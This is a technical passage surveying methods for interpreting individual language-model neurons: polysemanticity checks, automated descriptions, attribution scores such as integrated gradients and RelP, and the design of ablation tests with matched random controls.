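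These calculations assume that the negative examples are a random sample of non-technical text, which they usually aren't. If the neuron also responds to wedding speeches and the negative set contains none, adding more examples from the same sources won't reveal it. Matching topics and sources makes the problem worse, because it limits the negative set to text that resembles the positive set. A researcher therefore needs matched sets to choose neurons and a separate, broad sample to see what else activates them.

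### Strong and moderate activations in a broad corpus

The most direct check is to run the model on a broad corpus, draw 100 passages at random from those that activate the neuron, and label them by hand. For the neuron above, about 27 should be technical, give or take 4 or 5. The rest may have something in common, such as dates or legal language, or they may be a mixture.

Researchers more often look only at the passages with the strongest activations. This is quicker but covers little of what a neuron does. If a neuron is active on 10,000 tokens of a corpus, the top 20 are only 0.2% of the total. Those 20 might all come from error messages, while most moderate activations occur on recipes. Sampling passages from several parts of the activation range therefore helps. For a gated neuron, the sample should also include strongly negative activations, since a second feature may appear only there.

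The choice of corpus also matters. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran BERT on about 625,000 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, two collections of Wikipedia text, and novels. They recorded the 768 coordinates of BERT's final hidden state at a marker that stands for the whole sentence. For some of these coordinates, which they call neurons, they examined the ten sentences from each source that gave the highest values.

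In the Quora questions, the top sentences for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia collections, they described events and began with a date. In the novels, they were about people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each source alone would have led a researcher to a convincing but different explanation of the neuron.

Two annotators looked for shared patterns without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, compared with 14% of random sets. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four sources. Random directions in the hidden state had patterns in 82% of their sets, about the same rate as neurons.

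Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion partly by how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences from the four sources lie in different regions of the hidden space, and similar sentences lie close together within each region. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbours with something in common, even if the direction has no general meaning.

They also measured how often a word occurred at different activation levels, not just in the top sentences. Within a single source, the frequency of a word rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation for 23% to 30% of the word-neuron pairs they tested. Far fewer trends held across both the novels and the Wikipedia passages used for question answering. Only 3.0% of the pairs rose in both sources and 2.9% fell in both, though each figure would be about 1.5% if the two sources were unrelated. Some of the meanings therefore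 carry over to other text, but most do not.

The neurons in this study are hidden-state coordinates, and there is little reason to expect these to be more meaningful than random directions. The result may therefore exaggerate the problem for MLP neurons. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the neurons it studies, which predict a particular next word, are less prone to the illusion. The top examples for each neuron came from at least two parts of the Pile. However, the paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations were limited to one kind of text.

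### Descriptions that predict activations

Reading examples by hand is too slow for thousands of neurons, so researchers have language models write the descriptions. To score a description, they give it to another model, called a simulator, which predicts the neuron's activation on new text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

The score can reveal a polysemantic neuron only if the test text is broad. If the simulator predicted activity on exactly the technical passages for the neuron that is active on 60% of technical passages and 5% of others, the correlation would be 0.59 on contrast sets of equal size. It would fall to 0.38 on natural text with 3% technical passages, because most of the neuron's activations would occur on passages where the simulator predicts none.

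A single description also has to cover everything a neuron responds to, which often makes it vague. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, therefore give each neuron several descriptions:

- A language model writes a broad description from the passages that activate the neuron most.
- A second step splits this into single conditions, such as "activates on the # symbol in Python comments".
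- A clustering program groups similar conditions and picks one from each group as a starting point.
- Over up to five rounds, a language model proposes eight new versions per round, and the system keeps the one that best predicts the neuron's activations.

Liu and colleagues tested four layers in each of three models, using the 200 most frequently active neurons per layer. They found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. The final descriptions scored 0.39 to 0.66, and revision accounted for 0.05 to 0.10 of this. They compared these scores with those of the same system without revision, so the comparison doesn't show that several descriptions predict activations better than one good description.

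The number of meanings is hard to interpret because it depends on how finely the system divides them. One Llama neuron has six final descriptions:

- isolated symbols in code
- plus signs that mark added lines
- the # symbol in Python comments
- code with errors
- unfinished code
- the start of a comment line

A researcher looking for technical text might describe all six meanings as one theme, programming. Another neuron has three meanings, all about fields, keywords and functions in code. These details are useful, but they don't make the neurons polysemantic in the sense of responding to unrelated features.

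The choice of neurons and passages also affects the count. Frequently active neurons may have more meanings than rarely active ones, so the averages may not apply to a whole layer. The system starts from the strongest activations, so it can miss a meaning that produces only moderate ones.

### Contrasting similar inputs

Examples that strongly activate a neuron often share properties that the neuron doesn't respond to. If a neuron's top images all show a cat in a cardboard box, the neuron could be responding to the cat or the box. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by pairing each top image with a similar one that activates the neuron less than average. If the similar image shows a cat without a box, the neuron probably responds to boxes.

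The researchers first gave both sets of images to a model that can describe pictures and asked what only the strongly activating set contained. For 200 units, the model proposed 529 different labels on average, compared with 390 when it saw only the strongly activating set. The new labels also matched the units' activations better for most of the models tested.

To choose among candidate labels, they used an image encoder, a model that turns each picture into a vector, and subtracted what the two pictures have in common:

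v = p − γ(p·q)q

The vectors of the strongly and weakly activating pictures are p and q, both with length 1, and γ sets how much of the shared part to remove. The method chooses the label whose vector best matches the average of v over the pairs, with more weight on stronger activations. To test the labels, Bouanani and colleagues generated new pictures from them. These activated the units 14% more strongly than pictures generated from the labels of the method they had extended, which uses only the most strongly activating pictures. For one unit, the label improved from "spider" to "spider web".

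The subtraction can also remove the concept itself. One unit responded to elephants, but its paired pictures showed other animals in the same surroundings, so full subtraction (γ = 1) removed what the animals had in common and led to the label "elephant tree". Halving γ restored an elephant label. The risk is greatest when the pairs are very similar. In a test on skin images, the average similarity p·q was 0.96, which leaves only 28% of the vector's length after full subtraction. When the only available labels were the eight diagnoses, full subtraction did worse in this test than using the top images alone.

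All these tests used image models, and some of the units were dictionary features. The same method should be easy to try on text. If the passages that most activate a neuron come from a database manual, a researcher could look for similar pages that barely activate it. If those pages are just as technical but contain no code, the neuron probably responds to code. This reverses the contrast-set approach, since it starts with the neuron's activations and looks for the concept.

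### Reading a neuron's triggers from the weights

Every method so far depends on the text a researcher chooses. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) avoids much of this dependence for neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small by calculating from the model's weights how each word in the vocabulary would affect a neuron if the word occurred earlier in the text.

This is usually difficult because of how attention works. An attention head gives each earlier token a weight, which it calculates by dividing the token's score by the sum of all the scores. The effect of one token therefore depends on all the others. But Gibson found six heads in the first layer that spread their attention widely and for which this sum changes fairly little from text to text. One can measure the sums once on a single calibration text and then treat them as constants. The heads' combined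 effect on neuron j becomes a simple sum over the preceding tokens:

effect ≈ Σ (weight of the position) × (contribution of the token to neuron j)

Sorting the vocabulary by contribution shows which words raise or lower the neuron's input. For neuron 704, "British", "favour", "centre" and "£" are among those that raise it most, and "favor", "center", "mom" and "Texas" are among those that lower it most. The neuron distinguishes British and Commonwealth English from American English. The method found hundreds of neurons that respond to such properties of the surrounding text, including some that were inactive on the calibration text.

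A list like this covers the whole vocabulary and both directions, so it can reveal a second group of trigger words missing from a corpus. But it describes only the input from these six heads, and Gibson calculated it for one position with "the" as the current word. The method also relies on the first layer's simple input, which later layers don't have. The approximation is less reliable for programming texts, which gave unusual sums in two of the six heads.

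### When the overlap is just a shared word

A neuron may look polysemantic because it responds to a word with several meanings, and such words are common in technical writing. For example, a neuron that is active on "table" in both a database manual and a furniture catalogue may detect the word "table" rather than two unrelated concepts.

In April 2026, Ait Hou and Hwa measured how much words with several meanings contribute to the apparent overlap. They compared MLP activations on pairs of sentences that used either the same word or different words, with either the same meaning or different meanings. They tested 407 words, such as "bank", in nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters.

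In every model, activations were more alike for the same word with different meanings than for different words with the same meaning. In the largest model, LLaMA-2-70B, the average cosine similarities were 0.117 and 0.076. To express the size of the effect, Ait Hou and Hwa divided this difference by the full range between the first and last conditions:

lexical contribution = (same word, different meaning − different word, same meaning) / (same word, same meaning − different word, different meaning)

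In GPT-2, this fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the word itself matters less in later layers but still has an effect.

About 57% of the input pairs that activated neurons flagged as polysemantic shared a word instead of expressing unrelated concepts. This figure applies only to words with several meanings, so it doesn't measure how much polysemanticity is spurious overall. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard polysemanticity score for word identity, only 6.5% to 10.4% of the flagged neurons in GPT-2 lost the label. They call this a conservative estimate because the correction covers only the 50 clearest word detectors for each word. Dictionary features had the same problem, as 18% to 36% of those active on these words didn't distinguish between the two meanings.

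They also looked for sense-selective neurons, whose activations differ between two meanings of the same word by a Cohen's d of more than 2. These made up less than 1% of the neurons in nearly every layer they examined. Some may have passed by chance, because certain words had as few as five sentences per meaning. If activations were normally distributed and did not depend on the word's meaning, about 1.3% of neurons would still pass with five sentences per meaning, and about 0.03% with ten.

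Ait Hou and Hwa tested whether GPT-2 uses the sense-selective neurons by replacing those neurons' activations with the dataset mean at the position of the ambiguous word. They used 53 words and 142 neurons per group, and measured the change in perplexity, which rises when the model predicts text less accurately.

| Neurons replaced | Change on sentences with meaning A | Change on sentences with meaning B |
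|---|---|---|
| Selective for meaning A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for meaning B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Active on both meanings alike | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Replacing each group of selective neurons mainly harmed predictions for that group's own meaning, as expected if the model uses these neurons to tell the meanings apart. The evidence is much stronger for meaning B. Replacing random neurons lowered perplexity on meaning A by 0.64, a larger change than the 0.55 increase from replacing the neurons selective for A. The gap between the effects on the two meanings was 0.32 for random neurons, compared with 0.66 for neurons selective for A and 2.52 for those selective for B.

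## Estimating a neuron's effect on the output

Replacing activations, as Ait Hou and Hwa did, directly tests whether neurons affect the output, but each neuron or group needs its own run of the model. Testing every MLP neuron in Llama 3.1 8B separately would take 458,752 runs per passage. Gradients give a rough estimate of every neuron's effect at once, so researchers often use gradients to choose which neurons to test.

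### Difference times gradient

The estimate needs an output metric, a single number calculated from the model's output. A simple example is the logit of one word, which is the raw score the model gives that word as the next token. The gradient is how much the metric changes per unit of a neuron's activation when the activation changes very slightly. To first order, the effect of a larger change is

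attribution score = (activation on the passage − activation on a comparison passage) × gradient

Two invented neurons show why a large difference need not matter:

| Neuron | Difference | Gradient | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 3 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| G | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 |

F has the larger difference, but G's estimated effect is nearly seven times F's. F may detect technical text reliably and still have an output vector that later layers hardly use.

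The product also doesn't depend on the arbitrary scale or sign of a gated neuron's activation, because rescaling the activation or flipping its sign changes the difference and the gradient by factors that cancel.

The estimate can be wrong when the gradient changes between the two activation values. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 on the comparison passage and 1 on the technical one, and the gradient falls steadily from 2 to 0 between these values. The true effect is 1, but the estimate is 0 using the gradient on the technical passage and 2 using the gradient on the comparison passage.

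### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient over several steps between the two values:

attribution score = difference × average gradient along the way

In the example, ten evenly spaced steps (0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1) give an average gradient of 0.9, and a hundred steps give 0.99. With enough steps, the score equals the effect of moving that one neuron while the input stays the same. The effect of moving several neurons together may still differ from the sum of their scores.

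"Integrated gradients" can refer to several calculations. The original method gradually changes the model's input, while other versions change the neuron's activation directly. When the input changes gradually, the neuron's activation may change unevenly. Suppose it rises by 4 in the first half of the path, where the gradient of the output with respect to the activation is 1, and stays constant in the second half, where the gradient is 0. Conductance, one version, multiplies the change in activation at each step by the gradient at that step and adds the results, which gives 4. A common shortcut multiplies the total change by the average gradient, which gives 2.

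### RelP

RelP (relevance patching) uses a simplified model instead of many steps:

1. Run the model normally and record its internal values.
2. Treat some of these values as constants: the divisors in the normalisation steps, the attention weights, and the factor 1/(1 + e^(−z)) in Swish.
3. Calculate the gradients backwards from the metric, halving them wherever a gated neuron multiplies its two inputs.
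4. Multiply each neuron's gradient by its activation difference.

The halving prevents double counting. The gated neuron from earlier has gate·x = 3 and up·x = 2. With the Swish factor fixed at 0.953, its activation is 0.953 × 3 × 2 = 5.7. Multiplying either input by its gradient also gives 5.7, so the two contributions would total 11.4. Halving brings the total back to 5.7.

The simplified model gives the same output as the real one on that passage, but it may respond differently to changes. For example, RelP treats the attention weights as constants, so its estimate leaves out any effect a neuron has by changing which tokens the attention heads attend to.

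| Method | Gradient used | Backward passes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference times gradient | At one point | 1 | Wrong if the gradient changes along the way |
| Integrated gradients | Average over several steps | One per step | Slow, and imprecise with few steps |
| RelP | From a simplified model | 1 | Leaves out effects on attention weights |

### Choosing the output metric

All three methods estimate a neuron's effect only on the chosen metric. For verb agreement, a natural metric is the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. This difference is better than a single logit because a neuron that raises every logit equally doesn't change the model's predictions. It also equals the difference between the two forms' log-probabilities.

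A broad property such as "technical" has no obvious pair of words. Several metrics are possible, and each would favour different neurons:

| Metric | Neurons with high scores | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of a technical term minus that of a plain synonym | Those that promote specialist words | Covers vocabulary only, and one subject at a time |
| Log-probability of the actual next tokens in technical passages | Those that help predict technical text | Includes neurons that help predict any text |
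| The same, minus the log-probability of plain text | Those that help more with technical text | Keeps any confounds in the contrast sets |
| Output of a probe in a later layer | Those that strengthen the signal the probe detects | The model may not use that signal |
| Sum of the highest logits | Those that support whatever the model is about to write | Doesn't distinguish technical from plain writing |

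For example, a researcher could compare "myocardial infarction" with "heart attack" as continuations of "The patient had a". A neuron that promotes Latin medical terms would score highly here, but it might have no effect in text on other subjects, such as a bicycle repair manual. A sensible approach is to choose a few metrics in advance and check which neurons rank highly on all of them.

Researchers must also choose a comparison value. Technical passages rarely have close non-technical counterparts, so a researcher might use the neuron's average on the negative examples, or zero. If the value is zero, a neuron that is equally active on all text can get a high score. Arora and colleagues used zero in some experiments and removed 12 neurons by hand because these appeared in the results for every dataset, at many token positions.

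### Verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B

Arora and colleagues compared integrated gradients with RelP on subject-verb agreement, using four sentence templates. One template produces beginnings such as "The secretaries near the cars", which needs "have", and pairs each with a version that has a singular subject and needs "has". For each template, they ranked neurons on 300 pairs and tested the ranking on 40 others. The metric was the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the incorrect one.

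They took the highest-ranked units as a circuit, meaning a part of the model that might be responsible for the behaviour. They counted a neuron separately at each token position, so a circuit of 200 units may contain fewer than 200 different neurons. Two measures tested each circuit:

faithfulness = (metric with only the circuit − metric with no units) / (metric of the full model − metric with no units)

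completeness = (metric without the circuit − metric with no units) / (metric of the full model − metric with no units)

Here, leaving out a unit means replacing its activation with its average over the dataset. Suppose the metric is 5 for the full model and 1 with every unit at its average. If the metric is 4.6 with only the circuit and 1.4 without the circuit, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1. Despite its name, completeness should be close to 0.

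Both measures are necessary because the model may have duplicate mechanisms. If two separate groups of neurons can each produce the right verb, keeping only one group gives a faithfulness of 1. Removing that group instead has no effect, because the other still produces the verb, so completeness is also 1. This shows that the circuit isn't the whole mechanism.

The circuit of about 200 MLP neurons mentioned earlier came from RelP and was nearly perfect on both measures. Integrated gradients with ten steps needed more neurons. The hundredfold advantage of MLP activations over MLP outputs comes from the tests with integrated gradients, and a test on Gemma-2-2B gave a similar factor. Activations did better partly because their scores included more extreme values, so a few neurons added up to a large total effect.

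RelP's advantage may be smaller for larger components. On a benchmark that ranks attention heads and whole MLP blocks, Arora and colleagues found that RelP and difference times gradient both had an average error of 0.08 in Llama 3.1, while a version of integrated gradients had 0.10.

They also repeated the agreement test, this time ranking the neurons without paired sentences and using zero as the comparison value. MLP activations still gave the smallest circuits, and RelP again did better than integrated gradients. This matters for technical text, which has no true minimal pairs. However, the metric still compared two known verb forms, and the final test used pairs, so a suitable metric is still needed.

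Some of the most important neurons were polysemantic. Neuron 11158 of layer 30, for example, had the highest score at the last noun in sentences like the one about secretaries. It activates positively on the English word "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns.

### Capitals, sums and languages

In a second set of experiments, Arora and colleagues used the chat version of the model without paired inputs, and their metric was the sum of the five highest logits. They asked the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which requires it to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin.

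For the Dallas question, 257 neurons each accounted for at least 0.5% of the metric. The researchers selected 23 with meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying a group's activations by a fixed factor changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model answer with capitals of other states.

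The neurons were chosen by hand to match groups from an earlier study, and one factor was picked for each group, so the result is better evidence that such groups exist than that they make up the whole mechanism. In a more convincing test on all 50 questions, scaling the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

The researchers also looked for neurons connected with a labelled property. For each neuron, they calculated the AUROC of its attribution scores instead of its activations. This AUROC measures how well the neuron's contribution to the output separates examples with the property from the rest.

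On 10,000 addition problems, one neuron had an AUROC of 0.999 for sums ending in 1, although its automatic description was about the word "and" before lists. As a check, neurons were also tested for links to the remainder after dividing the sum by other numbers. For divisors that share no factor with 10, such as 3 and 7, AUROCs stayed between 0.4 and 0.6, so the high scores for the last digit are unlikely to result just from searching so many neurons.

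The language test used 54 prompts, six in each of nine languages, that each asked for the opposite of a word. Hundreds of neurons had an AUROC of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1 for a language, and many had an AUROC of 1. One neuron accounted for 24% of the metric on Hindi prompts and almost none of it on prompts in the other languages. But Arora and colleagues found no single neuron that controlled the output language.

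The design may explain part of this gap. Prompts in the same language share most of their words, so a neuron can separate the languages by responding to a single shared word. One of the neurons with a perfect score for English has a description about the word "Answer", which appeared in the English prompts. A German neuron has a description about "Ant", probably from "Antwort", the German word for answer.

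The metric also measures support for the model's most likely words, whatever their language. A neuron that helps produce the Hindi word for "small" gets a high score whether it contributes the meaning or the language. One could look for neurons that determine the language by subtracting the English word's logit from the Hindi word's. A search for technical neurons has the same problem, since a neuron may support the content of a technical passage without making the writing technical.

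### How far rankings agree

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) checked how much the ranking depends on the method. They studied verb agreement in Pythia-1B and ranked its neurons on 400 pairs of sentences such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet".

| Rankings compared | Shared neurons in the top 50 | Shared neurons in the top 1,024 |
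|---|---|---|
| RelP with zero or the paired sentence as the comparison | 50 | 944 |
| RelP with direct or total effects | 42 | 356 |
| RelP and integrated gradients with eight steps | 44 | Not given |

The first comparison probably agrees so well because the data were balanced. Suppose a neuron's activation is always 5 and each unit of activation raises the logit of "are" relative to "is" by 0.1. With zero as the comparison, the neuron scores 0.5 on plural subjects and −0.5 on singular subjects, where the metric is reversed, so its average score is zero. A metric that uses only technical passages is never reversed, so the neuron would keep its score of 0.5.

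A neuron's direct effect reaches the output without passing through later MLPs, whereas its total effect also includes the paths through them. Direct scores can underrate a neuron that works through later neurons, while total scores can count the same effect twice, once for that neuron and once for the later ones. When a neuron is ablated, later neurons can respond to the change, so the total effect better predicts the result.

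Two random groups of 1,024 from the model's 131,072 neurons would share about eight. The observed overlap of 356 is far larger, but about two thirds of the longer list still changed. The top few dozen neurons are therefore fairly reliable candidates, but which neurons appear further down the list depends heavily on the method.

Yao and colleagues treated the scores as hypotheses and tested them by intervention. They built a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head, partly by hand. All 18 neurons were in the top 35 of each ranking. They tested the circuit on 192 new pairs with two measures:

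- Necessity is the share of the preference for the correct verb that disappears when the circuit's activations are set to their averages. The preference fell from 3.48 to 0.76, so necessity was 78%.
- Sufficiency is how far the preference moves towards the other verb when the circuit receives its activations from the paired sentence. A full reversal would take it from 3.48 to −3.48. It reached −2.29, so sufficiency was 83%.

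On 80 sentences based on Wikipedia text, the figures were 73% and 82%, so the circuit also works outside the template used to find it. However, it failed when an adverb such as "often" came before the verb.

The number of neurons involved also changed during training. After 2,000 steps, when the model already had 99% accuracy, it took about 555 neurons at the subject's position to reach 50% on both measures. At the end of training, it took about 31. In ten training runs of a smaller Pythia model, the final number ranged from 6 to 255. The highest number came from a run that had a setback late in training. A count of "agreement neurons" therefore applies to one trained model, and another run of the same design may give a very different count.

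### Learning the ranking by training

Instead of estimating effects from gradients at a few points, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, train the attribution scores themselves. Each unit starts with a score of zero, and training repeats these steps:

1. Pick a random number k of units to keep, and a pair of inputs.
2. Convert the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k.
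3. Replace each unit's activation with a mixture of its current value and its value on the other input. A weight of 1 keeps the current value, and a weight of 0 replaces it completely.
4. Measure how well the model still produces the original answer, and adjust the scores to improve this.

For example, if three units have scores of 2, 0 and −2, their weights are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 when k = 1, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 when k = 2. Every weight rises with k, so the method learns one ranking that works for circuits of different sizes.

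With basic gradient descent, the method's scores after one training step are on average equivalent to a form of integrated gradients. Further steps can account for interactions between units, because each unit's score changes while other units are also partly replaced.

On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, the method scored an average of 5.6 for ranking connections between attention heads and MLP blocks, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The score is the average faithfulness over circuits of different sizes. A circuit that matched the full model at every size would score about 1, so 5.6 means that the circuits often gave the correct answer a much larger advantage than the full model did. The method is therefore useful for finding components that promote an answer, but its circuits don't closely reproduce the model's behaviour.

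*Matryoshka Attribution* notes this problem and adds a measure based on how often a circuit favours the correct answer, with more weight given to small circuits. It also extends the tests to single MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. In these neuron tests, the trained methods used 5,000 steps, whereas RelP needs only one backward pass per example.

The method can also use reinforcement learning to learn from a judge's ratings of generated text, so the metric doesn't have to be a formula based on logits. This version was used to rank changes in a model's weights rather than its neurons. If it also works for neurons, a judge could rate how technical whole passages are, which would measure the concept more closely than comparing the logits of a few words.

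## Switching selected neurons off

Attribution scores only estimate a neuron's effect on the output. Ablation tests that effect by replacing the neuron's activation, but the result depends heavily on the replacement value.

### Three replacement values

Zero ablation sets a neuron's activation to 0, so the neuron adds nothing to the residual stream. Mean ablation sets the activation to its average over a collection of text. Swapped-input ablation, also called activation patching or counterfactual ablation, sets it to the value it has on a different input, such as the same sentence with a singular subject instead of a plural one.

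Suppose a hypothetical neuron has an activation of about 5 on ordinary text and 6 on technical text, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Setting it to zero puts it ten standard deviations below its usual value. During training, later layers always received about five times this neuron's output vector, so removing all of it gives them inputs unlike any they were trained on. The model may then get worse at everything, which is poor evidence about the neuron's role in technical writing. Setting the neuron to its mean on non-technical text instead removes only the extra 1 that marks technical passages.

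Setting a neuron to its mean can also give it an abnormal value. A neuron that is at 0 on nine tokens out of ten and at 10 on the tenth has a mean of 1, a value it never takes. Swapped-input ablation avoids this because every value comes from a real input, but the selected neurons' values may still be inconsistent with the rest of the model, which is processing a different sentence.

Swapping can also do more damage than the other two methods. Suppose a model scores "are" 4 points higher than "is" after a plural subject, with 3 points coming from a group of neurons and 1 from the rest of the model. After a singular subject, the group contributes −3. If mean ablation brings the group's contribution to 0, the difference falls to 1 and the model still predicts "are". Swapping in the group's activations from the singular sentence makes the difference −3 + 1 = −2, so the model predicts "is". However,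 swapping has no effect on a neuron that has the same activation on both inputs, even if the model couldn't process either sentence without it.

Zeroing a hidden-state coordinate also differs from zeroing an MLP neuron, which removes that neuron's own contribution. For example, zeroing coordinate 512 after layer 12 removes everything the first 12 layers have added to that coordinate, and later layers can add to it again.

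### What to compare

Because any disturbance can harm a model's output, a test needs at least four things:

- the effect on the target concept
- the effect on other concepts, including close relatives of the target
- the effect of random neurons from the same layers with similar activation sizes
- held-out text for all these measurements

Random neurons make a fair comparison only if they are similar to the selected ones in activity and layer. Many MLP neurons are close to zero on most text, so setting them to zero changes almost nothing. Neurons that score highly on technical text are often strongly active there. If the comparison group is mostly inactive, the test shows only that a large change does more damage than a small one. Layer matters because a change in an early layer passes through more of the model than the same change in a late layer.

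Comparing against more random groups also makes a misleading result less likely. If the selected neurons are no more important than others, switching them off still has a one-in-four chance of doing more damage than switching off any of three random groups. With 99 random groups, the chance is one in 100.

### A design for technical text

For technical writing in Llama 3.1 8B, the test could go as follows:

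1. Choose the top 0.1% of MLP neurons, 459 in all, using the manuals, guidelines and other passages in the contrast sets. Make no further changes to the list.
2. Collect new technical and plain passages on topics that the contrast sets don't cover, such as beekeeping and tax law. Add contracts, French news and match reports to test for other effects.
3. Pair each selected neuron with a random one from the same layer. The two should have a similar average size of activation on general text, multiplied by the length of the output vector because the scale of an activation is arbitrary. Repeat this to get 99 random groups.
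4. Replace each selected neuron's activation with its mean on non-technical text. Shift its random partner's contribution to the residual stream by the same amount.
5. Measure the loss, which is the average negative log-likelihood of the actual next tokens, for each kind of text.
6. Repeat the test with zero ablation and with several group sizes.

The fourth step uses equal shifts because a typical random neuron's activation hardly differs between technical and non-technical text. Setting it to its own non-technical mean would barely change it, so the comparison would again favour the selected neurons.

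The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Held-out text | Intact model | Selected neurons ablated | Random neurons ablated, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 2.00 | 2.30 | 2.04 |
| Plain, same topics | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.64 |
| Contracts | 2.10 | 2.33 | 2.14 |
| French news | 2.40 | 2.43 | 2.43 |

Switching off the selected neurons raises the loss on technical text by 0.30, 0.26 more than switching off random neurons does. This excess is 0.02 on plain text about the same topics and zero on French news, so the damage isn't general. But it is 0.19 on contracts, so "formal specialist prose" would describe the group better than "technical writing". A test without contracts would not have shown this.

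If the selected neurons had no more effect than random ones, the model might not use them for technical text, or other neurons might have compensated for the loss.

### Sentences against lists of non-words

The language study by AlKhamissi and colleagues shows what remains uncertain when a test omits the second comparison. They gave ten language models 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 lists of 12 made-up words, and recorded every hidden-state coordinate after each layer. The material came from neuroscience, where researchers use the same comparison to find the brain's language areas. They then ranked the coordinates by a t statistic for the difference in activation size between sentences and lists. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 1% is 1,310 of 131,072 coordinates.

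They ablated the top coordinates and tested the models on separate benchmarks, including the minimal pairs of BLiMP, where guessing gives 50%. The intact models averaged 82.7%. The averages after ablation were as follows:

| Share of coordinates ablated | Language-selective | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125% | 71.7% | 82.5% |
| 1% | 58.7% | 80.8% |

Some models were far more sensitive to ablation than others. In Gemma-2B, ablating 46 coordinates lowered the BLiMP score from 81% to 56%. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, ablating 0.125% of coordinates lowered it by about two points.

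This is strong evidence that the selected coordinates matter more than typical ones, and the benchmarks were independent of the sentences used for selection. But it isn't evidence that the selected coordinates are specific to language. After the top 1% were ablated, several models continued "The quick brown fox" with gibberish. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model in this state can't do any task presented in words. Such a broad contrast may just find coordinates the model needs for all normal text.

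The random coordinates also weren't matched for layer or activation size. They came from the whole model, whereas the language-selective ones were clustered in certain layers. Matching matters in hidden states because a few coordinates can take extreme values. In Gemma-2B, ablating a random 0.5% left accuracy on a second grammar benchmark, SyntaxGym, almost unchanged at 79.5%, but ablating a random 1% reduced it to 65.9%. At least one of the three random groups probably included coordinates that the model depends on heavily.

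### When random units do just as much damage

To find coordinates involved in demanding reasoning, the same study compared hard sums with easy ones. For reasoning about other people's beliefs, it compared ten stories about someone who holds a false belief with ten about an outdated photograph or record. The results differed between models, and two of them show why random groups are needed.

In Qwen2.5-3B, ablating the top 1% of reasoning coordinates lowered accuracy on a set of mathematics questions from 48.8% to 39.8%. Ablating random coordinates lowered it about as much, to 39.4%.

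Ablating the belief coordinates in Phi-3.5-Mini reduced its accuracy on false-belief questions from 51% to 18%, but random ablation also reduced it to 18%. Both ablations raised accuracy on true-belief questions from 86% to at least 97%. The ablated model probably chose the object's real location more often, regardless of what the character in the story had seen. False-belief questions alone could not have distinguished this preference from a loss of social reasoning.

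With only ten stories on each side, many coordinates could also have scored high by chance or because of words such as "photograph". The contrast may therefore have picked the wrong units, so the failures don't show that these models lack specialised units for reasoning or beliefs.

### Grammar, one phenomenon at a time

A narrower contrast should identify units with a narrower role. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (December 2025) applied much the same method to each of BLiMP's 67 grammatical phenomena in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. They compared hidden-state coordinates on grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each phenomenon, they used 500 sentence pairs to choose the coordinates, set those coordinates to zero, and tested the model on the other 500 pairs.

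The choice of coordinates was stable. When they selected the top 1% separately on each half of the pairs, the two groups shared 63% to 95% of their coordinates, depending on the phenomenon. When they ran the same selection on grammatical sentences split at random into two sets, with no real difference between them, the groups shared only 1%. A coordinate therefore isn't selected just because its activations are unusually large.

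The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost on average.

| Share of coordinates ablated | Selected | Random | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.34 | 0.97 | 4.37 |
| 1% | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
| 5% | 15.17 | 12.72 | 2.45 |

Switching off the selected coordinates does more than five times as much damage as switching off random ones at 0.5%, but only 1.2 times as much at 5%. This is partly because a larger selected group includes lower-ranked coordinates, which have less to do with the phenomenon. A larger random group is also more likely to include coordinates essential to the model. If each of 30 layers had 20 of these, a random 1% would include about 6 of them and a random 5% about 30. Accuracy also won't fall much below 50% if the model is guessing, so differences shrink once both groups have done severe damage.

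The loss varied widely between models. At 1%, it was 20.9 points in Gemma-3-4B, 12.7 in Mistral-7B and 0.8 in DeepSeek-7B. The five models other than Gemma and Mistral lost 3.9 points on average. Across the 67 phenomena, Kryvosheieva and colleagues found no significant relationship between how consistently they could find the coordinates and how much damage ablation did. For technical text, finding the same neurons in two halves of the data would therefore not replace an ablation test.

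They also tried a form of mean ablation, which narrowed the gap at 1% to 7.88 points for selected coordinates and 5.82 for random ones. This seems to weaken the result considerably, but the replacement value was unusual because it was a single average over all coordinates in all layers, not each coordinate's own mean. In five of the models, that average was close to zero and the results were close to those of zero ablation. In GPT-2 XL, it was often far from zero, so the ablation may have set random coordinates to values abnormal for them. That could account for much of the extra damage in the random group.

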